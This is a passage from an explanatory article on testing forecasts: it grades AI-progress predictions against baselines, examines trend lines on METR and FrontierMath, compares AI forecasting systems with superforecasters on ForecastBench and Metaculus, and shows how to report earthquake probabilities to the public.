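For a quantity that grows steadily, this figure also shows whether the scenario was more accurate than a forecast of "no change". The scenario is more accurate whenever the pace exceeds 50%. If it predicted a rise of 100 and the actual rise was 65, its error is 35 and that of "no change" is 65. A more cautious forecast of half the predicted rise would have had an error of only 15.

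The 65% depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is sensible, since computing power is only one part of the scenario, but nothing in the grading suggests that the graders fixed the weights before seeing the outcomes.

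Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, and the graders compared this with OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. On SWE-bench, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5 percentage points, while the scenario was off by 10.5.

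The time-horizon forecast shows why forecasters should archive exactly what they predict. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the scenario's underlying model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The graders reported both figures, but a strict protocol would score the published curve because that is the forecast readers saw.

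The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. If partial hits count as misses, answering "no" to every prediction would have given the correct answer 36 times (52%), compared with 33 (48%) for the report. If partial hits earn half credit, the report leads by 57% to 43%.

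This resembles the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts. The writers chose mostly unusual events, such as particular mergers and technical advances, so being right about nearly half of them could show considerable skill. Measuring that skill would require an estimate of how often comparable events happen in a year. Some good insights also count as misses because of the one-year deadline. In 2023 the writers predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which happened, but only after the deadline.

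### One surprise, many misses

Nearly all of these exercises found that people underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than they have questions. If the four AI outcomes in the table from the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, which would almost rule out bad luck. If one cause, such as a general improvement in language models, could produce all four together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43, and bad luck would remain a real possibility.

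The AI Digest questions have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all partly measure the same general ability. If the forecast errors on each pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five questions would give as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent questions (5/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). Adding benchmarks from the same year would help little. Repeating the survey in later years would help more, as would asking about things that depend less directly on model quality, such as public opinion.

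Registering a baseline with each forecast would also make the results easier to interpret. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, overestimated most of the benchmark scores and forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $110 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026. A baseline of no change gives about $30 billion. Repeating the previous year's growth, measured from the corrected starting value, gives about $144 billion. Cotra's forecast will be closer than this trend if revenue ends the year below about $127 billion. But anyone who chooses the trend as a baseline now knows that two of the three companies had reached $100 billion by July, which Cotra could not have known at the time.

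## Testing trend lines for AI progress

A tester who uses "the current trend" as the baseline for an AI forecast still has to choose the scale on which the trend is straight, the score it starts from and the period of past data it covers. Different reasonable choices can change a one-year forecast by tens of percentage points.

### One benchmark, six forecasts

On Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The simplest trend forecast for the end of 2026 adds the gain made during 2025 to that score. Because this straight line can eventually pass 100%, a forecaster can instead convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), repeat the gain on that scale and convert back. If the score a year earlier was 24%, for example, the log-odds rose from −1.15 to −0.38. Repeating that gain gives log-odds of 0.40, which is a forecast score of 60%.

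| Score taken for the end of 2024 | Source of the score | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | OpenAI's own test of its o3 model | 57% | 60% |
| 18.7% | Epoch AI's best result for o3 | 63% | 67% |
| 2% | The record just before OpenAI announced o3 | 79% | 96% |

By September 2026 the best score was 94%. The log-odds line from 2% came closest, but there was no good reason to choose it in advance. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so a protocol that used the reported record on 31 December would have started from 24%. The same method would also have failed badly a year earlier. A forecaster who treated the jump from 2% to 24% as the gain for 2024, and repeated it in log-odds, would have forecast 83% for the end of 2025, about twice the actual score. Epoch AI's survey analysis reports that its writer had expected the 2025 score to be clearly above 50%, and attributes the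 miss partly to reading too much into that jump.

The comparison is also flawed because the benchmark changed. The scores for 2024 and 2025 come from its first version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed another five. If all of those errors had caused the scoring program to reject right answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, but backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised all scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

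The 94% score dates from after the revision, so it almost certainly refers to the new version. If re-scoring raised both starting scores by 30%, to 31% and 53%, the straight line would give 75% instead of 57%. Epoch AI has re-scored some older models, and a fair test would take the starting scores from those results.

### METR's doubling trend

Unlike a percentage score, METR's time horizon has no ceiling. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software and research engineering, and METR uses the time they need as a measure of difficulty. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits the curve

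*P*(success) = 1/(1 + e^[−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)]),

where *t* is the human time for a task and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because the probability is exactly one half when *t* = *h*. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

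METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each record-setting model's release date and draws a straight line, which implies that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The length of the interval depends on the window and on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the original tasks and for an expanded set:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks |
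|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Switching to the expanded task set raised the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, so a forecast of the horizon in hours has to name the task set.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

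However, multiplying a time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so models got through the easier range in those two years. Measured growth was faster in 2025, even though the harder range ahead was a reason to expect it to slow.

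### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, the record was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra forecast a record of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. The article's footnotes calculate what several trends would have implied, two of them based on doubling times from METR's original paper.

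| Rule | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 5 hours |
| Trend of 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| "Two doublings a year" | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| Trend during 2025 | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started from two doublings a year and added a little for the possibility that progress had sped up. Then METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Opus 4.5 had scored 5 hours 20 minutes on the same tasks in November. Starting from that score, the long-run trend would have reached 12 hours at the end of July, the trend since 2024 in mid-April, and the trend during 2025 at the end of March. Cotra concluded that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years, and guessed that the true horizon would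 exceed 100 hours by December.

The measurement was too imprecise to distinguish between these lines. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range contains all four trend forecasts for the end of the year, and its lower end is Opus 4.5's score. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours, then lowered it after finding a bug in its modelling.

### Running out of long tasks

The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. The expanded set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Opus 4.6 usually had six attempts at each of the 19 that Cotra counted as software engineering. It solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated.

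The problem was worse by June, when METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, based partly on information from Anthropic. The results are evidence against "no change", since Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but they are weak evidence about the slope of the trend.

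*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 2026 update on abilities relevant to AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is therefore a poor baseline for work that depends on judgement. The new tasks also make Cotra's January forecast harder to score, because it was about the horizon on an older set of tasks.

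Cotra suggests that trend lines may fail at long horizons because long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces. If AI systems learn to do the same, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any length. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability, and the past trend would not have predicted it. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long task.

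### Which curve forecasts best

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It used four records: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a general index of AI capabilities, a mathematics index and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, scored its predictions of later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They chose the main measure, the error over the following six months, in advance.

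On all measures except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

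This test is pseudo-prospective, and the winning curve benefits from hindsight. The researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been a turning point. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2024 would have had no data on reasoning models, and so no reason to draw a second line. The result supports the claim that progress sped up more strongly than the claim that anyone could have forecast the change.

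Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that a curve that levels off fits METR's data just as well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that it had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the comparison. A 20% error on a three-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 20% error on a three-minute one. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the two errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues also scored the curves on the data used to fit them, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair.

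Later models provide a better test. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. This curve is steepest around June 2025, when METR's records were 94 and 109 minutes, so its ceiling must be a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, five days after the last model in the data, with an estimated 4.8 hours on the same tasks, although the lower end of its interval was below two hours. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than three times the ceiling, and the change of tasks probably explains only part of the gap.

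Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language ability by another for reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last component slows, so past exponential growth can't rule out a plateau. The model stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. In November, METR reported continued exponential gains, which count against the model. Ge and colleagues offered it as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and their argument shows that extending a trend line assumes new breakthroughs will keep arriving at the old rate.

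Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested trend lines on 19 fixed open models, measuring how well past scores predict a model's score on newer material, such as next year's patents or medical papers. They also used a public leaderboard for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
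|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.5 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.8 |

The straight line was better than persistence for the next month but 38% worse for the next year. Chronos-2 had the lowest error in the first two columns, though only 3% below the best simple rule, and it did worse than persistence on LiveCodeBench. A fixed model's score changes only because the test material changes, whereas records rise because companies release better models, so these results don't mean that "no change" is a good forecast of AI records.

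### A projected date for parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) projected when language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued linearly, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

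The starting point matters here too. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would take 15 months to close. Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026, six months before the published date. The researchers had fitted their line to a series of models, so it need not pass through the latest record. Separate lines for the benchmark's two types of question gave March and June 2026, both earlier than the November date for the overall score, which is the average of the two types. This can happen because a different model led on each type, and the overall record has to come from a single model.

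The projection is a prospective test, and it can be compared with two earlier predictions. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that parity would take 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Parity before 2028 would favour Cowen's prediction, but it would be little evidence that progress follows a straight line, because the projection's 25-month interval is wide enough to fit many other curves. The width of the interval also means that failure to reach parity in November 2026 would not refute the projection.

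### Fixing the line in advance

A usable trend baseline specifies the benchmark version, who runs the tests, which models count, the scale, the time window and the fitting method. It should use the record score as of fixed calendar dates, so that nobody can later choose between the scores before and after a jump like o3's.

The protocol also needs a rule for benchmark revisions. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction-market question about the benchmark's hardest problems, switches to any updated version "with comparable difficulty". If a revision raises every score, traders could dispute whether the new version qualifies. It is safer for the operator to re-score the starting models on the new version, then recalculate the line with the formula already on file.

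The interval around the trend line should allow for changes in slope. On the original tasks, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2019 was 162 to 223 days, but the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The interval measured uncertainty about a single constant slope, and the slope had changed.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster expected 2.5 doublings during the year, about midway between the long-run rate of 1.7 and the 2025 rate of 3.4, and gave that slope a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings a year. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implied a measurement error of about 0.9 doublings. If the slope and measurement errors are independent, the total standard deviation is √(0.7² + 0.9²), or 1.14 doublings. Starting from 5 hours, the median forecast is 28 hours, with an 80% interval of 10 to 78 hours. The middle 60% runs from 15 to 55 hours, compared with Cotra's 15 to 40. Over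 three years, the standard deviation due to the slope would grow to 2.1 doublings, and the 80% interval would run from the median divided by 7.6 to the median multiplied by 7.6.

Forecasters can check such widths with pseudo-prospective tests. METR's record allows a few such checks. FrontierMath's is too short for a useful one.

Finally, the protocol should state how to score forecasts if horizons become too long to measure with the available tasks. If the tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours, the tester can ask forecasters for the probabilities that the record will reach 4, 8 and 16 hours, and add up the three Brier scores. Forecasters who expect 30 hours and 300 hours will then get nearly the same score, because the tester can't use the available tasks to determine which of them is right.

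## Testing AI systems that forecast world events

A tester can compare an AI system's forecasts of elections, wars or interest rates with those of skilled people or with a market price. The tester can also combine the system's forecasts with the market price and check whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose the answer to each question depends on two independent clues, each favourable half the time. The event has an 80% chance if both clues are favourable, 50% if one is, and 20% if neither is. Traders know only the first clue, so the price is always 65% or 35%. One AI system copies the price. Another has only the second clue, so it also forecasts 65% or 35%, but its forecast often differs from the price.

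| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected score when averaged with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Copier | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| System with its own clue | 0.228 | 0.216 |

Both systems are as accurate as the market price, and if skilled forecasters simply repeat that price, both systems match their accuracy too. But only the system with its own information can help someone who can already see the price.

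### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Bastani and colleagues describe rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them, called dataset questions, from series such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

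New models keep joining ForecastBench, so forecasters answer different questions and their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. For dataset questions, ForecastBench treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.10 on questions where C scores 0.12, and B scores 0.16 on harder questions where C scores 0.20. B has the worse raw score but the larger lead over C, so B ranks higher. The ranking is fair only if C is equally good on both sets of questions.

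ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's Brier score. It subtracts that score from the forecaster's, so a negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

The leaderboard then adds back the average difficulty and converts the result to the Brier Index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and said it doesn't affect the ranking.

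### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

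The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. None is low enough to reject the hypothesis, but that doesn't prove it true. The institute noted that many of the intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead. The result came about ten months earlier than the institute's central projection from March, but that projection was for two trend lines to cross, a stricter standard than a difference too small to detect.

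Seventeen entries on a preliminary leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions alone. Such early rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters there in March, but only one was by mid-April. The institute cautions that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up data and calculating base rates.

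#### The 2024 human sample

The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. Current AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a human sample that is two years old. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the facts about the sample are not in dispute.

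The objection limits what we can conclude from the result, but it doesn't show that people would win a new contest. The age of the sample could favour either side. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, then beating the market by a given margin is harder today, and the adjustment is unfair to the AI systems. The adjustment is unfair to the people if markets have become less accurate.

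The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* when he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He listed conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open challenge. Such questions are hard to score because only one side of the condition happens.

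### The score of a pure copier

ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous author, calculates the score a forecaster would get by only copying the market prices.

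The price that entrants see is about ten days old by the deadline, while ForecastBench measures difficulty with the price on the deadline. Someone who submitted the deadline price would have an adjusted score of zero. In August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.0769, so their Brier Index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. The older price is less accurate, with a Brier score 0.0076 higher on questions where both prices are known, so copying it would give a Brier Index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9.

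| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of standard models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copier of the price on the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The standard models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the market price. Their forecasts improved greatly when they were given it, but they would have done better by repeating the price unchanged. The superforecasters also had the price and referred to it in some of their written explanations.

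ForecastBench's documents support the main steps of this calculation. Bastani and colleagues confirm that market difficulty is the market's Brier score and that the values shown are typically ten days old. They point out that a forecaster copying those values could do better by looking up the current price.

#### What the 527 tests compared

Dominus then tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price entrants saw, but the test used the adjusted score, which subtracts the error of the more recent price at the deadline. An entry that copied the price it saw would therefore be expected to lose by 0.0076.

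The deadline price is still a reasonable baseline for systems that can search the web, because they could have found it. But the 442 figure must partly reflect the disadvantage some entries had from working with an older price, and the test doesn't show whether any entry significantly beat the price it was given. Dominus's simpler count does use the older price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than the baseline that copied it.

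Two forecasters came close to clearly beating the deadline price. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017), with neither p-value corrected for multiple comparisons. Dominus argues that no correction is needed because other people had singled out these two weeks earlier. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which drew attention in July by leading on many of the same questions. A clean test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after it drew that attention.

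The calculation also shows why comparing published scores from different months can be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the average market question in the pool had become harder. Their forecasts and their lead over the market were unchanged. Over the same months, the best AI system went from about 0.002 behind the market to 0.022 ahead, but the best AI score rose only from 75.8 to 76.6.

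### Adding information to a price

A forecaster who copies the market price with small random errors will score almost as well as the market but add no information. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) measured how much information an AI system's forecast adds to the price. It fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added the AI system's forecast to the model and calculated how much the log score improved, with a correction for overfitting.

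Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, language models added about 0.001 nats per question, and this did not increase as newer models arrived. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats. In the two-clue example, the system with its own clue would add 0.05 nats and the copier would add nothing.

The figure for models comes mainly from ForecastBench's routine runs of standard models. Systems that outsiders built with research tools did somewhat better, although Vaticinus, which itself develops forecasting systems, calls that evidence fragile. The result is therefore compatible with Cassi's lead over the market. The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions in the 2024 round. Dominus used the same round, so the two analyses aren't independent evidence that superforecasters beat markets.

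Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with the prediction market on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the gap would be wider, at 0.108 against 0.130. However, Good Judgment scored its own team, and the races were far from independent. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, which they did, so a single correct judgement about the national mood could explain much of the lead.

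### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human sample by giving people and AI systems, which it calls bots, the same new questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals with strong records on the platform had three days to answer each of 99 questions. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which also partly answers Good Judgment's objection about people working alone.

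Metaculus compared a combined forecast from the professionals with one from ten bots. To keep luck out of the selection, it chose the bots by their results on other questions in the tournament. The score for a question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so negative values favour the professionals. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

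| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last interval was calculated from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer average was closer to zero than the spring average but was measured less precisely, so it is not stronger evidence of equality. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for spring 2026 and the second quarter of 2025 don't overlap.

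Good Judgment was relying on the older results when it wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin". The spring analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), came out in September.

In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If the teams were evenly matched and the questions independent, that would happen by chance in only about one in a hundred tournaments. The bots still nearly matched the professionals' average score because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus had chosen the average score as its main measure in advance, so that remains the main result.

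The near parity also holds only for a selected team of bots. The best single bot in spring scored −4.5 against the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.1. Individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a live competition open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, before the summer competition had finished. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems.

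### Tests on past questions

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions that have not yet resolved, so results take time, and the tests cannot be repeated because the web that the systems searched has since changed. Developers therefore also test systems on questions that have already resolved, and accept the risk that the answers leak through training data or web search.

Kevin Murphy's system, BLF, updates a written summary of its beliefs as it finds new evidence. Its significant lead over the market price is promising, but it came from questions that had already been resolved. Even a small leak of information from after the price was set could produce such a lead. The live results for Cassi don't have this weakness, but they depend on a comparison that Dominus devised afterwards.

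The AIA Forecaster, another system built on language models, was less accurate than liquid prediction markets, in which many people trade. But combining its forecasts with the market's gave a better result than the market alone, so the system was adding information to the market price rather than just copying it.

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, again using past events with controls on what the model could know. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched the market. Its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, so its accuracy came largely from the market. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut came,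 but this example is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 100% scores only slightly better than one of 92% when right and is penalized heavily when wrong.

### Numerical series

ForecastBench's dataset questions are about numerical series, for which superforecasters are not the strongest comparison. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to forecast a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models already do that. An AI system that beats people on such questions may still do worse than a well-tuned statistical method.

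Many developers now use time-series foundation models, which learn from a vast collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. The complaints by Hyndman and by Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues about weak classical baselines apply to many published results for these models. Contamination also affects many of these results, since almost every dataset in the survey that Hyndman cites had already been used to train at least one of the models.

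A model's training data must end before the test period begins, for related series as well as for the one being forecast. For example, electricity demand in one region during a heatwave gives information about demand in the neighbouring region that week. If a model has trained on the first region's demand, testing it on the neighbouring region will overestimate how well it forecasts the future, even if that region's data were left out of training.

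For market prices, the natural baseline is "no change". It is hard to beat because traders act on any movement they can foresee, which moves the price at once. A model that explained 1% of the variance of daily price changes would have a mean squared error only 1% lower than that of "no change", and a tester would need about 3,100 trading days, or more than 12 years, for an 80% chance of a significant result. A model that fails to beat "no change" over one year may therefore still have a little skill, while a wide win over one year is more probably due to luck or leakage.

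Foundation models win some comparisons, as Chronos-2 narrowly did in most of Thomas and colleagues' tests on language-model scores. It was given no news text, so its advantage came from recognising patterns in the numbers.

Testing on live questions would settle many of these disputes because the outcomes can't be in any model's training data. Forecasters on ForecastBench have so far given only the probability of "yes", but the institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026. Testers could then give language models, time-series models and damped persistence the same series on the same day and compare the scores of their full distributions.

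## Reporting a tested forecast to the public

Most people who hear a forecast never see the tests behind it. They have to work out from a sentence or a map what might happen, how likely it is and whether to act. The table shows what a public forecast should state, using the example of an invented town after a swarm of small earthquakes.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more |
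| Place | Within 30 km of the town hall |
| Period | From noon on 4 May to noon on 11 May |
| Probability | About 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Baseline probability | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, in an ordinary week |
| Past record | In five years of live testing, the model forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more better than the long-run average did. Too few large ones occurred to test it on those. |
| What would change it | The chance will fall if the swarm dies down and rise if a magnitude 5 strikes. Next update at noon tomorrow. |

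In 2016 a California agency gave the wrong magnitude when it announced an earthquake forecast. After more than 200 small earthquakes near the San Andreas fault, scientists estimated that the chance of a magnitude 7 or larger earthquake on the fault had risen from 1 in 6,000 in an ordinary week to as much as 1 in 100. *Spreading the word on earthquake risks* (Lin, 2016) reports that the state's emergency office instead announced a higher chance of a magnitude 4.3 earthquake. The office corrected the announcement three days later, after the *Los Angeles Times* asked about it.

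### A hundredfold rise to 1%

A newspaper in the invented town could truthfully report that a large earthquake is "a hundred times likelier" than usual, which sounds like a reason to leave town. It could just as truthfully report that the earthquake is "99% likely not to happen", which sounds like a reason to do nothing.

The phrase "a hundred times likelier" leaves out the actual chance, and would be just as true if the chance had risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand. "99% likely not to happen" hides the rise, because the figure for an ordinary week, 99.99%, sounds almost the same.

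Suppose a shopkeeper can spend €50 to move fragile stock to the floor, which would save €20,000 worth of it in an earthquake. If the chance of an earthquake is 1% this week, compared with 0.01% in an ordinary week, the expected saving is €200 instead of €2, so the work is worth doing this week but not in an ordinary one. The shopkeeper needs this week's probability to decide whether to act, and the ordinary probability to know that the precaution is temporary.

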